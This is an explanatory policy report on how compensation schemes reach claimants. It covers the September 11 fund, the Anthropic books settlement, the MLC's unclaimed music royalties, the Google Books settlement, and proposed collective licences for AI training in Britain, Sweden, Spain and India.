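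A claim for a death required proof that the person had died, had been at one of the crash sites and had died because of the attacks. In a normal bankruptcy or class action, the claimant would have to gather that proof. Feinberg's staff assigned each claim to a case manager, who telephoned the family, explained what was missing and helped find it. The staff asked large employers for lists of the employees they had lost and for sworn statements that those people had been at work, so families did not have to prove this themselves. The armed forces supplied pay records directly. In Virginia, a family could not get a death certificate if nobody had identified the body, so the fund accepted a military casualty report and a court order instead.

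Staff also worked to reach families who were afraid to apply. The claim form asked for a Social Security or national identity number and allowed officials to share information with law enforcement, which alarmed the relatives of undocumented workers. Feinberg got the immigration service to assure him that it would not use the claims to start proceedings against them. The fund received eligible claims from the families of 11 victims confirmed to have been undocumented.

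The fund paid for 2,880 of the 2,973 deaths, or 97 percent, according to JURIST's *9/11 victim compensation report released; shows success, inequities* (2004). Most of the remaining families sued instead, and CBS News' *Most 9/11 Families Opt For Fund* reported that the families of only 30 victims had taken no action. The fund denied 45 death claims for lack of proof, some of which may have been false. It sent 28 claims of all kinds to investigators for suspected fraud, which had led to five criminal convictions by the time of the report. Generous help with evidence evidently did not attract large-scale fraud, although a public list of the dead made fraud harder.

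It is uncertain how much of this success was due to the help. The families had an exceptional incentive to claim, since $2 million is more than 600 times the payment for a book in the Anthropic settlement. Lawyers handled 90 percent of the death claims, and more than 1,000 lawyers worked for free through a single charity. Even so, many families delayed. Government Executive's *Making amends* (2004) reported that the fund had received only 2,191 claims, less than a third of the eventual total, by August 2003, four months before the deadline. Associated Press' *Sept. 11 Victims' Fund Claims Top 90 Percent* (2015) attributes much of the remaining non-filing to grief. Feinberg and colleagues list personal contact as one of five reasons for the high participation, but they were judging their own work.

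The fund paid a much smaller share of the injured. It received 4,435 injury claims and made awards on 2,680 of them, or 60 percent. The injury had to be physical, and the claimant normally needed medical records of treatment within 24 hours of the injury or rescue, later extended to 72 hours for some victims. Rescue workers had to have been at the site within 96 hours of the crashes, and other survivors within 12. Staff relaxed these rules in some cases, accepting testimony when an overwhelmed triage station had kept poor notes and waiving the treatment deadline for hundreds of rescue workers with documented breathing problems.

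The fund did not cover psychological injuries or illnesses that had not yet appeared, however much help a claimant had. Its reason for excluding future illnesses was that people would be undercompensated if they accepted money, and gave up their right to sue, before they knew how sick they would become. But someone whose cancer appeared in 2006 was too late to file a claim. Congress reopened the fund in 2011 for people with later illnesses, including workers who had cleared the debris, and claims can now be filed until 2090.

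Individual help of this kind would be hard to provide when payments are small. The Anthropic settlement's administrator expected to spend about $31 on each listed book, which would hardly pay for an hour of a case manager's time. Feinberg's other method, obtaining a single employer file that covered hundreds of claimants, costs less per person as the number of claimants grows.

### Who can show that a work trained a model

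To claim compensation, uranium miners, opioid patients and the families of September 11 victims all depended on records that somebody else had made. Writers who want to be paid for AI training depend on such records too, but the company that holds them is also the one that would have to pay.

The authors who sued Anthropic in August 2024 relied in their complaint on Books3, which outsiders knew about because it was part of a published training dataset. They then got access to Anthropic's internal files through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Those files showed much larger downloads from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, from which the authors' lawyers compiled the Works List.

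A single production of documents supplied the evidence for 482,460 works, while Purdue's claimants had to make tens of thousands of separate searches. Because the settlement pays for the download of a book, nobody had to prove that a model had trained on it. If that proof had been required, every claimant might have had to refute Anthropic's denial that its commercial models used these collections.

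Owners without a lawsuit have weaker evidence. *The Atlantic* has published searchable databases of Books3 and Library Genesis, but finding a novel there shows only that a developer could have taken it. Owners have better evidence if a model reproduces pages of the novel word for word, but models memorise only a small part of their training data, and a well-known passage might have come from a review or a fan site.

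### What the European summaries disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's AI Office issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". Developers have had to comply for new models since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2, 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the template requires less detail about licensed data.

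For text and images collected from the web, the template requires a large developer to name the top 10 percent of internet domains by the amount of content taken, but it does not ask for a list of works. A newspaper with a large archive can often find its site in a summary. A poet with a personal website is probably in the other 90 percent, and a novelist whose publisher's site is listed still can't tell whether the developer copied the novel. The Purdue fund had the same pattern, with the people who had the best records best placed to claim.

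As of December 2, 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, counted 80 published summaries and another 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have had one but did not. The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries for transparency and for usefulness. The table shows the usefulness grades.

| Usefulness grade | Summaries | Developers with summaries at this level |
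|---|---|---|
| A+ | 7 | Pleias, Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria AI |
| B+ | 4 | Hugging Face, Adobe, Domyn, OpenLLM France |
| C+ or C | 26 | Google, xAI, Amazon, Mistral, Nvidia |
| D+ or lower | 27 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, ByteDance, DeepSeek |

All 14 of the graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+. The grades depend on the lab's own scoring method, and a developer can comply with the template and still get a poor grade. Even so, several of the highest-graded developers built their models from openly licensed or paid-for material, so the people whose work they used have little to complain about. Owners are most likely to have an unpaid claim against the large commercial developers, whose summaries are among the least useful.

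The grades may improve as enforcement begins. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, 2026. The requests covered copyright compliance as well as safety and cybersecurity, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office can fine a developer whose summary falls short of the template, but the template would have to change before authors could learn from a summary which books a developer had used.

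California has a similar law, AB 2013, which does not expressly require a searchable list of works either (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Under the law, an illustrator might learn the source of a dataset and when the developer collected it. In November 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal appeals court to stop California from enforcing the law against it. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) criticises both the European and the Californian rules, arguing that a summary of a dataset's contents conceals the practices and standards that shaped it.

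### Can the copier supply the proof?

Injuries differ from person to person, and the evidence for them is private. Only a patient, their doctor and their pharmacist know whether the patient took OxyContin, so a fund that requires proof has to ask the patient. An AI developer, by contrast, has or had the files it copied, and can list them all at once. This is a strong argument for making developers prove which works they used, instead of making millions of owners guess.

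Some legislators have proposed shifting the burden of proof toward developers. The TRAIN Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2024 and again in 2025, would let copyright owners with a good-faith belief that a developer used their work obtain a subpoena for its training records. If the developer refused to comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. A bill introduced by French senators in December 2025 would presume use whenever there was a plausible sign of it, and the developer would have to rebut that presumption. Both proposals would give developers a reason to keep good records, which they would need to avoid or rebut the presumption.

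That incentive matters because developers can lose evidence just as pharmacies did. They filter datasets, remove duplicates and discard old versions, and a company that expects lawsuits has little reason to keep a complete list of what it copied unless the law requires it. The requirement would have to apply when the developer collects the data. An order to produce the list five years later would run into the same problem as in Purdue, except that the missing records would be the developer's.

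Developers object that a full list of their training data would reveal trade secrets, since they compete partly on which data they choose and how they mix it. A look-up service would disclose much less. An owner would submit a title, web address or file, and the developer, or an independent body holding its records, would say whether it appeared in the training data. The 23andMe estate similarly checked claims against its customer records. Competitors could still submit thousands of queries to map a dataset, so the service would need limits on who can ask and how often.

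A list of copied files also may not identify the people who wrote them. Unlike the books on the Works List, a short story copied from a forum has no ISBN or registration number, and the file may record only a web address and a date. The developer can prove that it copied the story, but the writer still has to prove who wrote it, perhaps by logging into an old account that the forum has since deleted. The more anonymous the source, the more the writer's situation resembles that of a miner looking for check stubs.

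The analogy with injuries is closest when a scheme pays for lost income instead of for copying. An illustrator whose commissions fell by half in 2025 can prove the drop with tax returns, but a list of training files can't prove whether AI, a recession or a lost client caused it. The scheme would also have to estimate what the illustrator would have earned otherwise, and whoever chose the baseline would decide many of the claims, as the NFL's doctors did. The September 11 fund usually averaged several years of earnings and left out years affected by a layoff, maternity leave or illness. It could check each victim's history by hand because there were fewer than 3,000 deaths. A fund for every freelancer who had lost work to AI would need simpler rules. A fixed payment to everyone in an affected occupation would require proof only of the occupation, much as RECA requires proof of exposure but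 not of its effect. It would also pay some people who had lost nothing.

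## What happens to money nobody claims

A compensation scheme nearly always has money left over, because some owners never file and others can't prove their case. That money can go to the people who did claim, to a charity or common purpose, back to the payer, or into a reserve for people who come forward late. Whoever stands to receive it has little reason to help find the missing owners.

### Who gains from each choice

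Dividing unclaimed money among the other claimants costs little to administer, because the administrator already has their details, and it keeps the money with people who suffered the same wrong. In the Anthropic settlement, the owners of 41,970 listed works did not file, which raised the payment for every other work from about $2,855 to $3,127. The owners with the most books, typically large publishers, gained the most.

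Courts call a payment of settlement money to charity *cy pres*, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible", because the charity's work should come as close as possible to helping the people owed the money. In *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), a US Supreme Court privacy case, Google had agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle claims that it passed users' search terms to other websites. The settlement gave roughly $5.3 million of this to six organisations, several of them university research centres, and paid ordinary class members nothing. Dividing that sum among the roughly 129 million members would have given each about 4 cents. Objectors complained that the class lawyers had attended some of the universities. The Supreme Court sent the case back on a procedural question without deciding whether such settlements are fair. Charity may be the only sensible use for 4 cents a person, but it favours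 causes that lawyers and judges already know.

If the payer keeps unclaimed money, it profits from a difficult claim form. In *Pearson v. NBTY* (2014), a federal appeals court rejected a settlement over joint-pain supplements under which the maker would have kept most of the money its customers didn't claim. The trial judge had valued the deal at $20.2 million, but only 30,245 people filed claims, for a total of $865,284. Judge Richard Posner concluded that the parties had made claiming harder than it needed to be. The NFL had a similar incentive in its uncapped settlement, since it saved money on every dementia claim that failed.

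A reserve protects people who claim late, but it reduces payments to those who claim earlier. Asbestos trusts hold money back for people who have yet to fall ill, which is one reason the median trust paid only a quarter of a claim's value. American states hold unclaimed money more generally. A company that can't deliver a payment usually has to hand it to the state's unclaimed-property office after a few years, and the owner or an heir can generally collect it at any time.

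### Matching a recording to a song

The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which collects American streaming and download royalties for songwriters and publishers, holds hundreds of millions of dollars that it has not yet been able to pay. The difficulty is that a streaming service knows which recording a listener played but often doesn't know who wrote the song. A record company may own the recording of a ballad, while three songwriters and their publishers own the ballad itself, and dozens of singers may have recorded it. The MLC's royalties are for the song, so it has to work backwards from the recording:

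1. Each month, the services report the recordings they streamed and pay the royalties due.
2. The MLC compares each recording's title, artist and identifying code with its database of songs. If it can't find the song, the royalty is unmatched.
3. For each song it finds, the MLC looks up who has claimed a share. If a song has two equal owners and only one has claimed, the other half of the royalty is unclaimed.
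4. The MLC pays the claimed shares and puts the rest in an account that earns interest for the owners.
5. As new registrations arrive, the MLC runs the unpaid recordings through the process again, which it calls reprocessing, and pays any owners it finds.

According to the MLC's *April 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026), services reported $81.9 million for that month's distribution, mostly for songs played in January. The MLC matched over 83 percent of that amount, but it paid out only $60.4 million, or 75 percent, of the $80.3 million it collected. Part of the gap is money for songs the MLC had identified without knowing who owned every share. Reprocessing yielded another $23.2 million that month from earlier periods, according to the MLC's *April 2026 Member Updates* (2026).

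The MLC initially matched 85 percent of the royalties in its 2025 distributions, and reprocessing had raised that to 90 percent by February 2026. Reprocessing had also let it pay about $205 million in additional royalties for the four years before 2025. The table shows what was still pending in February 2026.

| Category | Amount | Share of all royalties processed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
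| Unmatched | $328.2 million | 7.8% | The song |
| Matched but unclaimed | $260.5 million | 6.2% | The owner of some or all of the song |
| Held | $26.2 million | 0.6% | The outcome of a dispute or other legal question |
| Total | $614.9 million | 14.6% | |

The MLC matched about 92 percent of the money to songs but paid out roughly 85 percent. The unclaimed share is nearly as large as the unmatched share, although the MLC already knows which songs earned the unclaimed money.

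Some songwriters never register because they think another organisation is collecting for them. BMI's *Review Your Songs Today To See if You're Eligible for Royalties* (2026) reminds members that MLC royalties are separate from the performance royalties BMI, an American collecting society, pays them. A self-published songwriter can receive regular cheques from BMI for years while the MLC holds other money for the same songs.

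Registering too many times can also block payment. *Closing the Gap Between Royalties Earned and Royalties Paid* (Thiede, 2026) describes co-writers who each sign up with a different publishing administrator, a company that registers songs and collects royalties for a fee. If each administrator registers the song with slightly different details, it appears as two or three songs until somebody merges the entries, mostly by hand. Some artists also hire several administrators to be thorough, and the competing claims delay their money. Thiede manages operations at Songtrust, one such administrator, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but a company that files these registrations is also in a good position to see how they go wrong.

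### Distribution by market share

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 115*, the MLC must keep unmatched royalties for at least three years and then distribute them to the copyright owners in its records according to their market shares. According to the MLC's *Market Share Distributions*, payments will begin in April 2027 with the royalties left over from January 2021, and each month the MLC will distribute the leftovers from one more past month. Within each streaming service and each of its offerings, such as a subscription tier, the MLC will divide the money among songs in proportion to what each has already earned.

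Suppose one subscription tier generates a $1,000 pool in a month, and listeners play four songs. The figures below are invented and leave out interest.

| Song | Royalty earned | Paid at first | Share of leftovers | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, fully claimed | $600 | $600 | $150 | $750 |
| Album track, fully claimed | $160 | $160 | $40 | $200 |
| Co-written song, one of two equal owners has claimed | $80 | $40 | $10 | $50 |
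| Song never matched | $160 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $1,000 | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |

The MLC paid $800 at first and has $200 left, so it pays another 25 cents for every dollar already paid. In general, if a fraction *u* of the pool is left over, each dollar paid at first grows to 1/(1 − *u*) dollars. The money left over from the unmatched song and the missing co-owner adds $150 to the hit's earnings.

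Now suppose the writer of the unmatched song registers it before the distribution. The writer collects the $160, which leaves the MLC only $40 to share among songs that have earned $960. The registration costs the hit's owners $125, because their total falls from $750 to $625. If the writer registers after the distribution, the hit keeps its $750 and the writer gets nothing for that month, because the statute lets the MLC pay a late owner only while the money is still undistributed.

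The rule has a reasonable basis in how services calculate royalties. A pool's size depends mainly on the service's revenue, and plays determine each song's share. If nobody had played the unmatched song, the other three would have divided almost the whole $1,000 anyway. But listeners did play it, and its writer earned $160 that other people will receive.

### The independent songwriters' objection

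Independent songwriters have opposed the rule for years. Billboard's *Copyright Office Recommends MLC's Distribution of Pre-2021 Unmatched Royalties Not Occur* (2021) explained that the major publishers typically have the largest market share and the best systems for getting their songs matched. Little of the unmatched money therefore comes from their songs, but they would collect most of it. Houghton (2026), in *ARTISTS*, repeated the objection in November, warning that the royalties of unregistered musicians would be "legally handed over to the major publishers".

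This is partly an exaggeration, since every registered song gets the same percentage increase. In the example above, a self-published songwriter who has claimed $40 receives another $10, and the hit's owners receive $150 on $600. The statute also requires publishers to pass at least half of these payments to the songwriters whose music earned them, regardless of their contracts. But these protections help only people the MLC has already found, and most of the money still goes to the largest catalogues.

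Houghton also wrote that the MLC would start distributing more than $424 million in April, but that is roughly what streaming services handed over in 2021 for unmatched songs played before the MLC existed. According to the MLC's *Looking One Year Ahead*, the sum was about $397 million after judges set the final royalty rates, and the MLC has since paid out more than $229 million of it and will deal with the rest later. The first distribution, for January 2021, will be less than $7 million. The MLC expects the following months to be similar, which would put the total for 2027 below $63 million.

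The April 2027 deadline doesn't apply to all unclaimed royalties. If the MLC keeps to one past month at a time, it won't distribute unclaimed royalties from January 2026 until April 2032. A songwriter who registers at the end of 2031 could still collect for those plays but would have lost the royalties from January 2021 to September 2025.

The MLC argues that it has given owners ample time. It plans to keep matching until each distribution, so it will have spent about six years on the 2021 royalties, twice the legal minimum. In 2021 the US Copyright Office recommended waiting at least five years, counted only from when the MLC's claiming tools were fully working. The MLC also says that further matching brings diminishing returns. Fewer than 5 percent of the recordings still unmatched have earned more than $1 in total, and the others have earned an average of 5 to 6 cents.

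Spending an hour to find the owner of 6 cents would be absurd, so it makes sense to stop looking for the owners of most recordings, but not all of them. Nearly all the money must belong to the owners of the small minority of recordings that earned more, because even 500 million recordings at 6 cents each would account for only $30 million, less than a tenth of the unmatched total. Streaming services pay the MLC's running costs separately, so a longer search for the owners of the valuable recordings would delay payments to registered owners but would not reduce anybody's royalties.

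The MLC also lets members search the unmatched recordings and propose matches, and anyone can look up a song to see whether every share has an owner. A public dashboard, *Unclaimed Accrued Royalties*, shows how much remains from each month of 2021 and projects the distributions for the following year. Before 2021, each service kept its own unmatched royalties, and songwriters had no comparable way to look for them. But a search tool helps only people who know that the MLC exists and suspect that it owes them money. The songwriters most likely to lose their royalties don't know about the MLC or suspect that it owes them anything.

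Critics also worry about who makes the decisions. Publishers hold ten of the 14 voting seats on the MLC's board and songwriters hold four. A committee of five copyright owners and five songwriters writes the distribution policy, but the board has to approve it. In a statement carried by The Trichordist, a blog about artists' rights, songwriters' groups supported a congressman's call for a more balanced board and better outreach to the owners of unmatched money. The board can't keep the money, and the statute requires it to be distributed by market share. But the board influences how hard the MLC searches for owners and how long it waits, and most of its members represent the kind of company that gains when the search ends.

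The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, reviewed the MLC in 2026 and was satisfied with it overall. She kept it in its role but recommended better database tools, fuller disclosure of match rates and more openness about how it invests the money it holds, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation* (2026).

*How To Get Rich Without Even Trying* (2023), a legal article on the MLC, proposes using the unmatched and unclaimed royalties for a fund that encourages songwriters to create new work. Publishers would then no longer gain from missing owners, but the missing owners would benefit only if they won a grant, and registered songwriters would lose payments that the law now promises them. Congress would also have to change the statute. A smaller change would let the MLC hold back, say, a tenth of each distribution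 for owners who appear later. In the $1,000 example, a $20 reserve could have paid the late writer only one-eighth of the $160, and the hit's owners would still have received $135 of their extra $150.

### The rest of the Anthropic fund

The Anthropic settlement also gives unclaimed money to other claimants, but on a much shorter timetable. An author who finds an eligible book on the list in 2027 can no longer collect if the publisher didn't claim it either.

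Some payments to claimants will still go undelivered or uncashed. The plan is to redistribute that money among the claimants who were paid, then give whatever remains to charity. If 1 percent of the $1.378 billion goes uncollected, that leaves $13.8 million, or about $115 for each of the 119,876 claims, which is well worth sending. If 1 percent of the second round also goes uncollected, about $1.15 per claim remains. Sending that would probably cost more than $1.15 per claim, so claimants would lose almost nothing if it went to charity.

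The settlement's timetable was easier to justify than the same timetable would be for the MLC. The administrator could write to somebody about nearly every listed book, whereas the MLC often doesn't know which song the money is for. The settlement also concerned a single past event, while the MLC receives new money every month and so will always have new missing owners. The same would be true of any continuing licence for AI training.

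### The Google Books settlement

Unclaimed money was a central issue in a legal fight over an earlier plan for digital books. Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking the copyright owners, and the Authors Guild and several publishers sued in 2005. Under a settlement announced in 2008, Google would have paid $125 million, including at least $60 for each book it had already scanned and $34.5 million to set up a Book Rights Registry. Google could then have sold access to out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected, and 63 percent of the revenue would have gone to those owners.

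The registry was to be a nonprofit body run by authors and publishers. It would have kept a database of owners, searched for those who had not come forward, and passed on Google's payments. Many owners would never have appeared, because their publishers had closed or because they had died and their heirs didn't know about the rights. Under the 2008 agreement, revenue unclaimed after five years would have gone largely towards the registry's costs and then to the owners who had registered.

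The US Department of Justice objected in 2009 that this set registered owners against missing ones, because the registered owners would run the registry and would earn more if it found fewer people. The parties rewrote the agreement that November so that an independent trustee would look after the unclaimed books. After five years the registry could spend up to a quarter of the unclaimed money on searching for owners, and after ten years it could ask a court to send the rest to literacy charities. The new version also dropped most foreign books, keeping only those registered with the US Copyright Office or published in Britain, Canada or Australia.

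Judge Denny Chin rejected the revised settlement in March 2011. The lawsuit was about scanning books and showing short extracts from them, but the agreement would have let Google sell entire books, including books whose owners had never heard of the case. Chin thought that Congress should decide who may use unclaimed books and on what terms. He was also concerned that Google would gain an effective monopoly over them, since a competitor could not get permission from owners nobody could find. About 6,800 class members had opted out, and Chin suggested that many of the objections would disappear if the settlement covered only owners who chose to join, but the parties never reached such an agreement. In 2013 he ruled that Google's scanning and extracts were fair use, which copyright law allows without payment. An appeals court agreed in 2015, and the owners who would have received at least $60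 a book got nothing from the case.

Congress has not passed a law on unclaimed books. For songs, it passed a law in 2018 that lets services stream music whose owners have not been found, as long as the services pay the royalties to the MLC. This is roughly what Chin had said a court should not do. But the law gives royalties that remain unclaimed to registered owners, an arrangement the Justice Department had opposed for books. Missing songwriters have no independent trustee, and they cannot claim royalties that have already been paid to others.

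## Membership and registration rules in licences for AI training

Opt-in, extended and mandatory licences for AI training differ most clearly in how they treat an author who does nothing. An opt-in licence leaves the author's work out, and the author gets no money. An extended licence includes the work unless the author objects, and the author gets paid if the collecting society finds them. A mandatory licence includes the work whether or not the author agrees, but the author usually has to register to be paid.

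A licence can cover many more writers without many more of them being paid. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on the work of one million writers and pays a collecting society £20 for each writer its licence covers. The society has 200,000 members. An opt-in licence covers only those members, so the society collects £4 million and pays 200,000 people. An extended licence covers all one million writers, so the society collects £20 million, and if it can trace another 100,000 writers, it pays 300,000 people. The extended licence covers five times as many writers, but the society pays only 50% more people. It also holds £14 million for the 700,000 writers it can't find. If it eventually shares that money among the writers it has found, each of them receives about £67 in total, although the developer paid £20 per writer.

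### Opt-in licences in Britain, the United States and Sweden

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) is a British nonprofit that sells organisations licences to copy published work. According to *CLA announces development of Generative AI Training Licence*, the agency planned to launch an AI licence in the third quarter of 2025, particularly for authors and publishers who couldn't negotiate their own deals. The licence covers only text, which developers can use to train a model, to fine-tune one (train it further on specialised material), or for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering a question. Serena Dederding of the CLA told a UK parliamentary committee that direct deals tended to involve larger developers and larger publishers and news organisations, and that many creators could not yet reach that market.

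The CLA works through two societies. Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) represents more than 4,500 publishers and paid out over £48 million in 2024/25. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) represents more than 125,000 writers. Both already know whom to pay for ordinary copying, so paying the same people for AI training would cost relatively little.

A writer who belongs to neither society must hear about the licence, join ALCS, to which the CLA refers interested authors, tell it what they have published and agree to AI use. Even then, if the writer assigned the copyright to a publisher, the publisher probably decides whether to offer the book, and does so through PLS. Cost is unlikely to deter publishers. Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* reports that PLS charges nothing to join, keeps a little over 5 percent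 of the money it handles, and lets members go on making their own deals.

It is unclear whether anyone has been paid under the licence yet. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) page about it, *AI training licensing for businesses*, has an enquiry form for developers and offers to indemnify customers against infringement claims, but it names no developer that has signed and gives no figure for payments. A developer may have signed privately, though the CLA would have good reason to publicise a major customer.

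The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) has made more visible progress on licensing workplace use of AI than on licensing training. *CLA signs landmark agreements at IFRRO mid-year meetings 2026* (2026) describes a deal with Australia's Copyright Agency that lets each society include the other's works in its workplace AI licences. A British writer can therefore be paid for use in Sydney without joining an Australian society. The deal covers employees who put an article into an AI tool, but not companies that train models on millions of articles.

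The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) in the United States also began with workplaces. Gervais and Finlay explain that it added AI rights to the annual licences it sells to businesses, so customers can use articles in AI tools for internal work. Because one fee covers both this and ordinary copying, it is hard to tell how much of the money pays for AI. The CCC has since begun to license external AI training, according to *CCC AI Licensing Suite*, a directory entry that dates the announcement of four AI licensing options to March 3, 2026.

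An American author whose publisher hasn't joined the CCC would have to sign up directly. Much of what businesses copy is academic work, and its writers may not receive the money even if their publisher has joined. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* points out that academic researchers seldom receive direct financial returns from their work.

STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music in September 2025. The first company to operate under it was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that helps people make songs with AI. STIM paired the licence with software meant to trace which songs influenced an AI system's output, which would give it a basis for dividing the money. But Songfox is much smaller than the companies that build the leading models,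 and its fees would be correspondingly small.

Similar licences are uncommon elsewhere in Europe. *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a series on the copyright blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, quotes a 2025 Council of the EU questionnaire as finding that licensing by collecting societies for AI training "remains rare in the EU". The series gives two reasons why opt-in schemes struggle. Small and independent creators often lack the knowledge or time to join, so the catalogue stays incomplete and a developer that buys the licence still risks claims from everyone outside it. Societies also have little bargaining power over large AI companies, which can deal directly with the biggest publishers. The creators who most need a society's help may therefore be the ones whose works it struggles to license.

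### Extended licences and the Nordic model

Extended licensing began in the Nordic countries in the early 1960s, when broadcasters needed permission to play more music than they could clear song by song. Norway's National Library has used an extended licence to put nearly all books published in Norway before 2001 online for readers in the country. Authors can have their books removed.

The Nordic laws also let non-members claim payment. Under Swedish law, for example, an author who isn't a member of the society can demand payment from it, but must do so within three years of the year the work was used. An author who never hears of the licence can't meet that deadline, so the protection works much like a claims process.

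Extended collective licensing suits a small country where most professional writers belong to an organisation and the licence covers books in the national language. AI training uses work in many languages, much of it by writers who belong to no such organisation. A Swedish society might represent most Swedish novelists, but a developer also wants work by Brazilian bloggers and Indian journalists, who have no reason to read the society's notices and would probably not use their rights to opt out or to be paid.

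Spain became the first EU country to try extended licensing for generative AI. The government published a draft decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later after strong opposition from authors' organisations, according to the second part of Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. One weakness was the opt-out rule, which would have given developers ten working days to stop using an author's work but didn't explain how this applied to a model already on the market. Removing the influence of one novel from a finished model is very difficult without retraining it from scratch. Opting out would therefore have protected authors who did so in time, but might have done very little for an author who learned of the scheme a year later.

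EU law creates another difficulty, particularly for inactive owners. A 2019 directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved the right. National law can't override this exception, so a national extended licence can cover only works whose owners have already reserved the right.

If an illustrator in Seville has pictures on her website and does nothing, the exception lets a developer train on them for free, and the Spanish licence would never have applied to her. To be paid under the licence, she would first have had to add a reservation that software can read, then not opt out of the licence, and then be found by the collecting society. To refuse AI training altogether, she would have had to opt out of both the exception and the licence. An extended licence usually has the advantage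 of covering people who have taken no action, but under current EU law it would cover only those who had reserved their rights.

An EU-wide law could remove that problem and spare developers from buying up to 27 national licences, which would defeat much of the purpose of collective licensing. Wolters Kluwer says an extended licence could be the most balanced compromise if legislators can settle these questions. Collecting societies also preferred it in the Council's questionnaire.

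### India's proposed mandatory licence

In December 2025, a committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed the most ambitious of these schemes in its working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment*. According to *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, a critique by the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at Jindal Global Law School, the scheme would work as follows.

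1. The law gives every AI developer a licence to train on all copyrighted works to which it has lawful access. Owners cannot refuse.
2. A committee consisting mostly of government nominees sets the royalty as a percentage of revenue and reviews the rate every three years.
3. Developers that have commercialised their AI systems pay that percentage of their global revenue each year to a central nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). They also owe royalties for past training.
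4. Each developer files a form describing its training data, which helps CRCAT divide the money between categories such as books and recordings.
5. CRCAT passes each category's share to the member organisation responsible for it. That organisation pays the people who have registered their works, whether or not they have joined it.

The scheme removes two obstacles that excluded many people from other funds. Nobody has to prove that a particular model used their work, and authors don't need to belong to a society. But non-members have to register their works before they can be paid. This is a lighter requirement than American copyright registration within five years of publication, since an author could presumably register after the training had taken place. The requirement still excludes anyone who never hears of it, and a foreign owner could question whether it complies with the Berne Convention's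 ban on formalities.

The Shroff Centre argues that the organisations could not check the registrations. Copyright protects almost any original text, photograph or recording, so people create millions of eligible works every day. An organisation would have to confirm who made each one, remove duplicates and exclude AI-generated material. Because applicants needn't show that a developer used their work, the centre calls the plan "essentially, a free-for-all". The working paper suggests watermarks and digital fingerprints as safeguards, but many creators have neither the tools nor the knowledge to use them.

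The centre also expects the payments to be too small to matter. Suppose developers owe $100 million a year and the scheme costs nothing to run. If 100 million people register, each gets $1. If ten million register, each gets $10. At those sums, having a person check one application could cost more than the payment. The scheme can therefore pay meaningful amounts only if most eligible people don't register. If only 100,000 do, each gets $1,000, which is worth the cost of checking, but nearly everyone whose work helped to train a model gets nothing.

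The working paper's alternative to equal shares is to weight payments by signs of a work's value, such as web traffic, citations or awards. This would make some payments worthwhile, but it would reward people who were already successful. The Shroff Centre notes that a work's value to readers may also differ from its value for training. The organisations would choose the method, and non-members would have no vote. Non-members' position would be much like that of unregistered American songwriters, whose royalties depend on a board that publishers dominate.

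Some developers might also avoid paying. India's Copyright Act applies only to acts in India, so a company could train its model abroad and sell the service to Indian customers. The centre warns that the royalty would push training abroad and burden start-ups that have revenue but no profit. The government could tie the payment to sales in India instead, which would be harder to avoid but would look more like a tax than a copyright licence.

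The legal basis for the plan has also become less certain. When the Shroff Centre wrote its comments, no Indian court had ruled on whether training infringes copyright. The Delhi High Court has since decided the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI, in what *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the first Indian decision to consider the question. *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* (Thyagarajan) reports that the court differed with the government's paper and held that developing language models would become economically unviable if developers needed licences from many sources. That is a good reason not to require thousands of separate licences, but a weaker objection to the single licence the committee proposed, which was meant to solve the same problem.

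The committee had promised a second working paper by February 2026, within two months of the first. In October, the Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had still not prepared it. India therefore has a detailed design for a mandatory licence, but no law, no royalty rate and no body to collect the money.

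### Can collective licensing work at this scale?

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that any of these models can work for general-purpose AI. Her 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* assesses whether collective licensing of training data is feasible. It considers statutory payments and levies on commercial AI products, according to *At the boundary* (2026), the introduction by Ho, Nyarko and colleagues to the journal's special feature. Large publishers may be able to negotiate licences, but individual authors face such high transaction costs that collective licensing is infeasible without some intervention.

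Samuelson's *Generative AI* (2025), the slides for a November talk, sets out the obstacles to licensing works for AI training. A developer that wanted permission for everything would have to ask everybody who had ever posted online, and much of that material has incomplete information about its owner. Even for books, it can be unclear whether the author or the publisher has the right to license training. Outside music, the United States lacks collecting societies with enough rights. Samuelson thinks it unlikely that the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) has the rights to make deals at the scale developers need.

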